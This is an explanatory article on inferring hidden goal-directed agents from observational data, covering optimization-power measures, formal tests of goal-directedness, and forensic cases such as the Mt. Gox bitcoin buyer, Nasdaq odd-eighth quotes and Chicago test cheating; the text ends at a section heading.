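# Detecting Hidden Optimizers in Observational Data

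## What a hidden optimizer leaves in the data

Detecting hidden optimizers means using records of ordinary events to work out whether an unseen agent has been steering a market, an online discussion or a physical system toward a goal. The methods come from market surveillance, forensic economics, research on bot networks, control engineering and causal inference.

In late 2013 the price of bitcoin rose from about $150 to more than $1,000 in two months. On 50 of the 65 days up to the end of November, an automated buyer was buying bitcoin on Mt. Gox, then the leading exchange, through a series of accounts that never sold. Traders spotted the pattern only in early 2014, after the exchange's internal transaction history leaked. Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, later concluded that the purchases had probably caused the spike. Could someone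 watching the market that November have detected the buyer from public data alone?

An optimizer is any process, human or machine, that pushes outcomes toward a goal and would push differently if the means to that goal changed. The second condition excludes a rock that rolls down a slope until a wall stops it, but includes a smuggler who takes another road when one is closed. An optimizer is hidden when the observer does not know that it exists, what it is or what its goal is. Optimization pressure is the push it exerts on outcomes, measured against what would have happened without it, and its footprint is the difference it makes to recorded data.

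Both definitions refer to a world without the optimizer, which nobody observed. A baseline is a model of what the data would look like in that world (statisticians call it the null model). A signature is a specific pattern that a stated kind of steering should produce and ordinary causes should not, such as dozens of accounts that each spend exactly the same sum and then become inactive.

The analyst usually has only observational data, meaning records of events the analyst did not influence. An intervention is a deliberate change to the system, made to see how it responds. For example, switching off the Mt. Gox buyer on randomly chosen days would have shown its effect on the price fairly directly. Occasionally an outage or a new rule provides similar evidence by chance, which researchers call a natural experiment.

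*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains mathematically why the on/off comparison matters. Ruffini treats a world and its regulator, such as a room and its thermostat, as two coupled computer programs, and measures a record by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Ruffini calls the regulator good if the record is simpler with it on than off, so that the gap Δ = K(off) − K(on) is positive. As the gap grows, explanations in which the regulator carries little information about the world become exponentially less likely.

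An analyst can infer much less without the "off" record. A cellar, for example, keeps a steady temperature without a thermostat. In an appendix, Ruffini describes a world that multiplies its output by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends only zeros then produces a perfectly simple record while carrying almost no information about that world. Even one matched pair of on and off records can mislead, because a coupling can simplify the output by chance, though in one class of systems the probability of a Δ-bit drop is at most 2^(1−Δ). An analyst with observational data has only one record and does not know whether it is the "on" one.

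### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on steering. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimization power = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least this good)

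P₀ is the probability in the absence of optimization, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls the default distribution. If all outcomes are equally likely, it is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Each halving of that share adds one bit. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, which is 2 bits. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, one in a million about 20, and one in a trillion about 40.

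The score measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present, and Yudkowsky infers that highly optimized events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them.

### Systems that return after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) focuses on how a system responds to disturbances rather than on improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations toward a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. A program that computes the square root of two by successive correction qualifies, because if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the later steps correct it. A building site with its crew also qualifies, because the crew will replace a wall that somebody removed overnight.

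Billiard balls in motion do not qualify as an optimizer, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge gives it. Flint also excludes a bottle cap, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in. Under a definition based only on narrow outcomes, the cap would wrongly count as an optimizer, since it confines water to a tiny share of the places where water could be.

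Flint's category includes more than optimizers. A ball in a valley belongs to it, and so does a tree, although no separate part of the tree does the steering. Agents differ from these systems mostly in the range of disturbances they can absorb. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. Similarly, a price that returns to the same level after every shock might be held there by a manipulator, or by ordinary traders who buy whenever it looks cheap. To tell which, an analyst needs an unusual disturbance that blocks the ordinary route back, and an analyst who can't intervene has to wait for one.

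### The missing goal and the missing baseline

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline, and an observer looking for a hidden optimizer has neither. Different assumptions about them can give very different results for the same data. Suppose a price rises on 40 days out of 50 and the goal is as many rising days as possible. If each day is normally a coin flip, independent of the others, the chance of 40 or more rises is about 1 in 84,000, a score of 16 bits. If prices in that market normally rise on 55 percent of days, the score falls to 12 bits. In a boom, with rises on 75 percent of days, it is 2 bits. If the hidden goal was instead a flat price, the same record would count as a failure to achieve it.

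A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco takes little optimisation in Berkeley and a lot in a desert, so an observer has to know the default before measuring. Another commenter points out that it is circular to infer a system's goal from its typical behaviour and then score that behaviour against the goal. In the extreme case, if the final outcome is always taken as the target, every history scores highly and the measure becomes meaningless.

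Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, answers the extreme version with Bayes' theorem. Twenty heads in a row are exactly as probable from a fair coin as any other sequence of twenty, about one in a million. They are still evidence against the fair coin, because a simple rival hypothesis, a coin that always lands heads, predicts them with certainty. If one coin in 10,000 were like that (an invented figure), the odds after twenty heads would be about 105 to 1 in favour of the trick coin. A coin rigged to produce a particular jumbled sequence would also predict that sequence with certainty. But about a million different rigged coins are possible, and the prior probability of any particular one is so small that it cancels the advantage of predicting the sequence perfectly.

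So a fit to a goal is some evidence of an optimizer when the goal is simple or the analyst named it beforehand. Altair's general measure of simplicity is again Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it for every record, but Ruffini notes that ordinary file compressors give an upper bound.

Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty and described it as a kind of accounting. Some of the evidence goes to justifying the assumption that an optimizer exists, some to inferring its goal, and some to inferring its strength. Only what the inferred optimizer then explains, or better still predicts in advance, counts as a net gain. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, provided that the analyst tests the inferred goal on data not used to infer it. It does not supply a baseline, and the lack of one causes most of the practical trouble.

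### From surprise to evidence

Even with the right goal and baseline, a score in bits expresses a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at least as good as the observed one if no optimizer is present. Briggs's *Everything Wrong With P-Values Under One Roof* quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys's classic complaint that using such probabilities can lead to rejecting a true hypothesis because it failed to predict "observable results that have not occurred". The relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if an optimizer is present than if none is.

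An improbable outcome can be evidence against an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supposes that any optimizer in the system would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome then counts against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries, because an optimizer would not have stopped there. Less extreme assumptions still weaken the evidence. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to finish in any one-bit interval between 0 and 100 bits. Its chance of landing between 10 and 11 bits is 1 in 100, while the chance with no optimizer is 1 in 2,048. The likelihood ratio is about 20, far below 1,024. Judging how strongly an improbable outcome supports an optimizer therefore requires a model of what the optimizer would do, as well as a model of what would happen without one.

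Gandal and colleagues report that the price at Mt. Gox rose on roughly 80 percent of the days with suspicious purchases and on 55 percent of the others. One rising day therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/55, or 1.45, which is very weak evidence. Fifty days with 40 rises, treated as independent, would give a combined ratio of about 970. This overstates how well the method works, because nobody had the 80 percent figure before the leak, and the ratio is exactly 1 against a rival hypothesis of plain enthusiasm in which prices also rise on 80 percent of days.

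The probability that an optimizer is present depends on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have an optimizer. If the base rate is low, the probability can be low even when the likelihood ratio is large. The following invented counts describe a detector that screens 10,000 stocks for manipulation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
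| Optimizer present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No optimizer | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, 90/5 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or the same 15 percent probability. Despite the detector's high recall and low false-alarm rate, more than five in six of its alarms are false because manipulation is rare in this example.

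### Five claims

"Someone is manipulating this" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the rest. In rough order of difficulty they are:

1. The data are unusual. This needs only a baseline. It can also fail while a strong optimizer is at work, since a good thermostat leaves a very dull record.
2. Something pushed them. This is a causal claim: without some particular influence, the record would have come out differently. Rare events happen unaided, so unusual data do not establish it.
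3. The push served a goal. A storm can push a power grid far from its normal state without aiming at anything. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, are among those who have built formal tests for this step.
4. One controller was behind it. Many people who want the same thing, or react to the same news, can produce a pattern that resembles a conspiracy.
5. The controller was an AI system. Automatic execution does not show this, because a few lines of ordinary code can buy until the money runs out.

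Attribution is the step from "something unusual happened" to a named cause or a single controller, and investigators do not always establish the cause before the controller. In the leaked Mt. Gox records, 49 accounts each spent exactly $2.5 million before the next one started, which made a single controller very hard to doubt while the motive was still guesswork. Part of the motive remains guesswork. Gandal and colleagues report a theory, first posted on Reddit, that the exchange was covering up an earlier theft of some 650,000 bitcoins. The operator's identity came out at a trial in Japan, where the former chief executive, Mark Karpelès, confirmed that the exchange itself had run the accounts and that the trades were automatic.

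## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

The automated buyer on Mt. Gox bought bitcoin day after day, but a program that someone had started and forgotten could have done the same. To show that behaviour serves a goal, an analyst has to rule out mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour without having one. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, mostly in small artificial environments where they know the right answer. Some need only a record of behaviour, while others need experiments.

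### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step toward it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people credit a thing with beliefs and desires when this helps them predict it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

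To turn this into a probability, Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of many possible devices, and separately those of many possible agents:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over devices d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over goals u

Here x is the sequence of inputs, y is the sequence of actions, and the weights w are prior probabilities that add up to 1 on each side. The term π_u(y | x) is the probability that a roughly rational pursuer of goal u would have acted that way. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

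P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The ratio M_g/M_d is a likelihood ratio, and the starting probability of one half is an assumed base rate.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device picks each step based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows more than 10^14 deterministic devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes errs. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path, which measures how badly each description predicted it. A description that scores one point lower than another gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

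| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An optimizer can be detectable even when it is inefficient. The straight run favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but it favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1 because that balloon was hard to reach and a device would rarely have got there.

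The last two rows show how much the result depends on which hypotheses are included. The agent's score of 30.3 on the path between two balloons comes from a model that allows changes of goal. With one fixed goal the score is 92.1, and the device description scores much better. For the random path, the method gives a 92 percent probability of a device. But a model that gives each of the four moves equal probability would score 138.6, better than either description. The posterior only compares the two descriptions, so the better one can still be poor.

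This test suits an outside analyst better than most other tests because it requires only a record of inputs and actions, a list of possible goals, and enough knowledge of the surroundings to work out the best step toward each goal.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the comparison has two weaknesses. When a system makes only a single left-or-right choice, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of its behaviour. And a comparison based only on what a system did can attribute a purpose to something that fits by chance, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe and is therefore optimal for stopping the flow.

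"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this condition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The same condition separates the smuggler, who would adapt, from the rolling rock, which would not.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of getting the cheese are:

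choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese and a clockwork mouse wired to go right both choose right every time. They end up in the right-hand square on 75 percent of trials and find the cheese on 70 percent. Every outcome is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many trials of this kind we observe.

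If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, the success rates of going left and going right swap. The real mouse switches to the left, and the clockwork mouse keeps going right. If each mouse follows its rule on nine trials out of ten (an invented figure), each choice of left favours the hypothesis that the mouse is real by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1.

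Moving the cheese does not rule out every mechanism, because a slightly better machine could head for the side where the cheese usually is. Changing the means, in this case the ice, can expose mechanisms that changing the goal does not. If the cheese is back on the right and the chance of slipping is 75 percent, choosing left succeeds 70 percent of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese learns to choose left, while the machine still heads right.

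Kenton and colleagues also test whether the system values something for its own sake. Suppose the chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The mouse has to know about the change before it can respond, so Kenton and colleagues keep each change in place over many trials and measure behaviour after learning has settled. The result also depends on the time scale. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so on its own it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trading script may follow a fixed rule all afternoon, and its owner may rewrite it next week. An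 analyst who looks only at the afternoon will classify the script as a mechanism rather than an agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which goals they serve. The assumptions include that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can alter every relationship in the model. They leave to future work when observational data would be enough, the only kind of data available in the searches for hidden optimizers considered here.

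Passing the test also reveals little about the number of controllers. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure labels them a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent whenever we can successfully predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed, whether or not the group has a leader.

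### Leader or follower

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, constructed a small case in which watching is useless. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads, choosing its direction at random. The other tries to match it but takes a random step 10 percent of the time. A record of their moves fits either story, because the joint probability of the two moves factors both ways:

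P(B, R) = P(B) · P(R | B) = P(R) · P(B | R)

However long we watch, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5. Déletang and colleagues then forced red to the left. A blue follower would nearly always go left too, while a blue leader would do so only half the time. The probability that blue was the leader fell to 0.361 if blue went left and rose to 0.823 if it went right. One push is weak evidence, but if blue moved the same way as red in ten independent pushes, the odds would be about 300 to 1 that it was the follower.

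Real records usually have timestamps, and the order of events often helps. The order can also mislead, because a trader who moves second may be reacting to the same news as the first trader rather than to the first trader's move.

In a second experiment, two agents had to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. The floor was sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Both agents went to the correct end about 99 percent of the time. The researchers then moved the reward without changing the floor. One agent still found it 99.6 percent of the time, while the other did no better than chance because it had been using the floor to choose a direction.

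Knowledge of similar agents can partly replace an experiment. Déletang and colleagues saw an unknown agent take a red reward once, in a room with one of two gates open. They estimated a 99 percent chance that it would also have taken red if the other gate had been open. This estimate relied on their assumption that every agent prefers either red or green, and on their having trained agents of both kinds. Without such a reference population, they write, counterfactual claims about a particular agent are not meaningful. Market investigators have something like this population in their files on proven manipulations, but an analyst looking for a new kind of optimizer has no equivalent.

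### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The analyst first names a candidate goal as a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every achievable level of success, the analyst then takes the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond a goal and a degree of competence. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, minus the accuracy of pure guessing:

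MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_m(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the model policies π_m. For a single decision, each model policy chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the choice approaches optimal.

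Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, which is equally often on the left and on the right, and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 percent, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0. We can read the score as evidence per decision. Fifty such choices by the 80 percent mouse would typically favour the hypothesis that it is pursuing the cheese over the hypothesis that it moves at random by about 15,000 to 1.

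That comparison tests for a goal against random behaviour, but an investigator usually needs to rule out a mechanism. If the cheese is nearly always on the right, the clockwork mouse follows the optimal policy and scores the full 0.69. If the cheese is equally often on each side, half of the mouse's moves go the wrong way and its score drops to zero. As with the yes-or-no test, the circumstances have to vary to distinguish a goal from a mechanism.

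In experiments on a small windy grid beside a cliff, MEG fell toward zero as policies became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the policies were still optimal, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. When an algorithm searched for the goal instead, MEG stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest target squares, which fitted a narrower goal than the real one. An investigator who infers a goal from behaviour alone could also settle on one that is too narrow.

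One theorem in the paper is useful when a system's final goal is unknown. If a system can affect a distant target only through some nearer variable, it must be at least as goal-directed toward the nearer variable as toward the target. An investigator can therefore test whether a trader is steering a price without knowing why the trader wants it high, provided that the trader can achieve the real aim only through the price.

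MacDermott and colleagues state that nobody can compute MEG from observational data alone. Records can show how the system behaved, but the analyst must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. This is easy in a computer game but impossible for a past market, such as bitcoin in 2013. The score also depends on which variables the analyst chooses. It may be misleadingly low if they don't include the real target, and any deterministic policy can get the maximum score when measured against its own actions.

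### Can anyone measure agency at all?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now or an end to its hunger, and a score applies only to the goal the analyst specified. Measurement is even harder when agents respond to each other's expected choices, as they largely do in markets. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

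They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it has a goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success using the internal activity of a language model. Their classifier could distinguish models trained on sparse feedback from models trained on dense feedback. However, sparse feedback is only a stand-in for having a goal, and outside observers rarely have access to a system's internals.

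*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that deciding whether a system is an agent requires first choosing where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Without some restriction on goals, every system qualifies as an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. This excludes the clockwork mouse but not a mechanism whose rule changes with its surroundings for reasons unrelated to a goal, so the analyst still has to specify a goal for which some behaviour would not be optimal.

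Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They look instead for a condition that every agent must meet. They distinguish systems that only react to inputs, systems that have a memory but process it by a fixed rule, and systems whose rule changes in response to their own past outputs. Only the third kind could be agents, and even these need not be. In simulations, Kagan and colleagues fed each device a slowly changing wave and tracked how strongly its output followed the input. The strength settled to a constant in a fixed-rule device with memory and kept changing in one whose rule changed.

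An analyst who has only a record of the behaviour can at best use this condition to narrow down the candidates. Outside influences can also make the strength of a response drift, and the definition of a purely reactive system explicitly allows this. The condition would exclude a fixed trading script, even if the script's owner is the optimizer the investigator is looking for.

The sceptics seem right that there is no neutral scale. The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, an agent only together with its designers for Kenton and colleagues, and not an agent for Kagan and colleagues. But an investigator doesn't need a neutral scale, only to know whether one stated goal predicts the behaviour better than a stated alternative. The investigator can test this with a likelihood ratio, so long as both hypotheses are fixed before anyone looks at the data. Rajcic and Søgaard are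 open to such measures as practical tools, provided that users make the assumptions explicit. Their objection still applies to motive, because "raise the price" and "raise the price to hide a theft" predict the same trades until something happens that would matter to only one of those goals.

### Finding a time when the goal or the means changed

Analysts who can't intervene must rely largely on natural experiments to detect a hidden optimizer. They can look for periods when the supposed goal, or the means to it, changed, and check whether the behaviour changed in response.

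Suppose someone usually buys a company's shares when the price falls close to $100. The buyer may be a borrower who must repay a large loan if the price closes below $100, or ordinary traders who think the shares are cheap at that price. If both hypotheses predict purchases on 80 percent of the days when the price gets that low, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the record is. If the lender then lowers the threshold to $90, the borrower has little reason to keep the price from falling below $100 and might buy near that price on, say, 10 percent of such days, while ordinary traders would still buy on 80 percent. Five such days in a row without purchases would favour the borrower hypothesis by (0.9/0.2)^5, or about 1,800 to 1.

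That figure assumes that the borrower knew about the new terms and had time to react, and that the change did not affect ordinary traders. If the lender relaxed the terms because the company's prospects had improved, everyone may have changed their view of what price is cheap.

If behaviour does not adjust to a change, the optimizer may have been unable to adjust. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore first tests what an agent can do, then rearranges its grid in ways that keep the task equally difficult. An analyst working from records can at least give more weight to changes that left the goal within reach. It also helps to predict both where the behaviour should stop and where it should resume. Traders who had lost interest in the shares would also stop buying at $100, but they would not start again at $90.

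## Choosing a baseline and a signature

An analyst who suspects hidden steering first has to decide whether to search the records for anything unusual or for one pattern that a stated scheme would have to produce. The general search needs fewer assumptions, but its results are much weaker evidence of an optimizer.

### General anomaly detectors

A general anomaly detector learns what most records look like and scores each record by how far it departs from them. The simplest kind fits a probability distribution and measures the distance from its centre. With several variables, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

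D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the record, μ is the average record, and Σ is a matrix describing how much the variables vary and how closely they move together. Suppose a share's trading volume and the size of its price move have a correlation of 0.8. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. A day with the same volume but an average price move has a distance of 3.3, because heavy trading usually comes with a large price move.

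An isolation forest finds outliers without fitting a distribution. It picks a variable at random, splits the records at a random value, and repeats this until every record is alone. A record that lies far from the others takes few splits to isolate. In a sample of 256 records, the average is about 10 splits, so a record that averages only 4 over many rounds stands out.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress each record into a few numbers and then rebuild the original from them. If most of the training records are ordinary, it rebuilds ordinary records well. A large reconstruction error means a record breaks the regularities the network has learned.

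All three methods detect rare events, whether or not anything directed them. They give high scores to a surprise merger or a broken data feed, and low scores to steering that affects most of the records. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers were avoiding half of the available prices in most of the market's leading shares. A detector trained on those shares would have treated the avoidance as normal and flagged the shares without it. A cartel that holds its price steady is also hard to find this way, because each day's price is close to the average.

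The analyst needs some idea of what a cartel would do before adding a variable that would reveal it, such as the variance of the price over a month. A general search also covers many patterns, so it can find some by chance. If an analyst checks 1,000 unrelated patterns and flags each one that would appear by chance 1 percent of the time, the analyst will flag about 10 even if there is no optimizer. A general search is therefore most useful for suggesting a suspect pattern, which the analyst then has to test on other data.

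Economists who look for concealed behaviour more often start by asking what someone with a particular goal would do, and what traces that would leave in the data. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys this work, including studies of road builders who skimp on materials and of violations of UN sanctions.

### Values that are missing

A Nasdaq dealer continuously posted a price at which it would buy a share (the bid) and a higher one at which it would sell (the ask). The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask across all dealers, and investors pay it as a cost of trading. Dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar. A dealer who wanted more business could improve on the best price by an eighth, so in a competitive market odd eighths should have been about as common as even ones. If every dealer avoided odd eighths, the inside spread couldn't fall below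 25 cents. No dealer could keep the spread that wide alone, because any rival could post a better price.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that odd-eighth quotes were almost completely absent for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares, including Apple. Differences in trading activity did not explain their absence. Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

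Many economists were not persuaded that the dealers had colluded. In September 1995 the Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of finance specialists, pointed out in its *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* that as many as 60 dealers traded the most active shares and that new ones could enter easily, which makes a cartel hard to sustain. Brokers also often sent their orders to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best price, so a dealer who posted a better price might gain little business. Godek (1996) argued in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* that this practice, called preference trading, explained the missing quotes without collusion.

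Investigators had evidence that the economists lacked. According to *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), the Department of Justice began its inquiry shortly after the study became public, and its staff listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded calls between traders. Traders also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in testimony that, by convention, dealers whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in even eighths, while dealers with a narrower gap could also use odd eighths.

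If dealers follow this convention, odd eighths should be scarce, and dealers in the same share should not mix gaps of 5/8 and 3/4 of a dollar, because it would then be unclear which half of the convention applied. Nasdaq's rules allowed that mixture, but the SEC found it less than 0.8 percent of the time. The SEC also found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally for the same shares on Instinet, a private trading system closed to retail customers.

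The Instinet comparison is a better baseline than a theory of how quotes should be distributed, because it compares the same shares and the same dealers. It does not rule out preference trading, since other dealers did not have to match a better Instinet price for their own customers. But preference trading does not readily explain why dealers avoided one particular mixture of gaps.

The cost to investors is less certain than the existence of the convention. An earlier study found that when companies moved from Nasdaq to another exchange, spreads fell more for even-eighth shares than for others. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, accepts that some dealers tried to fix prices but attributes that difference entirely to 21 thinly traded shares with very wide spreads. Benston also cites several studies that found no sudden drop in the spreads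 of the other affected shares in May 1994. A journal rejected Benston's paper, and the association that oversaw Nasdaq had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research, but the objection about the 21 shares is specific enough to check.

### Identical answers followed by a reversal

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answers on standardized tests. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers on many answer sheets. This raises the class's scores without teaching the pupils anything, so their progress the following year should look unusually poor. A talented teacher also produces a large gain, but more of it should last.

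One of their two indicators measures the rise and the reversal:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Ranks run from 0 to 1 among all classes in the same subject, grade and year. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If the second rank is 0.50, the score is only 1.15.

The other indicator combines four measures of suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt calculated the first by predicting each pupil's answer to each question from the pupil's background and past and future scores, then searching for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. The other three measure how similar the answers in a class are overall, whether the similarity is concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils miss easy questions while getting hard ones right.

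Nobody knew what scores would have been without cheating, so Jacob and Levitt built a baseline from the classes least likely to have cheated, those with fairly ordinary answer patterns. In these classes, unusual answers were only weakly related to large score rises and reversals. The researchers extended this relationship to the classes with the most suspicious answers and counted how many more had large rises and reversals than it predicted. From this excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. The estimate assumes that the relationship would have been the same among honest classes with the most unusual answers.

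They checked this in two ways. When they assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating. And in spring 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the normal test. Here are the reading results, in points on the test's scale:

| Type of class | Gain on the normal test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
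| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Average for all Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested |

The retest was an intervention, and Jacob and Levitt had classified the classes before it took place. Its results show that combining the two indicators separated cheating from good teaching, which a search for large gains could not have done. The method still missed a lot. When Jacob and Levitt changed three consecutive answers to correct ones for a quarter of the students in a class, it caught the change only 4 percent of the time.

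### Bunching at a threshold

When a reward depends on a number crossing a threshold, someone who can alter the number has a reason to push it just past the threshold and little reason to go further. The signature is an excess of cases just on the rewarded side and a shortage just on the other. The baseline is usually a smooth curve fitted to the counts of cases further from the threshold.

A threshold can also show whose numbers are worth altering. From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. Changing the answers of a pupil far below the norm, or already above it, would not help. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils who had previously scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm. The probation policy also raised the estimated rate of cheating on a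 given test by 0.43 percentage points in classes whose past results were one standard deviation below average, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. It had no significant effect in classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear from probation.

Honest effort can produce the same bunching, because a teacher may give extra lessons to the pupils just below the norm. Bunching at a threshold therefore shows that people respond to the reward, but the analyst needs other evidence, such as answer patterns, to determine how they respond.

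### Prices that vary too little

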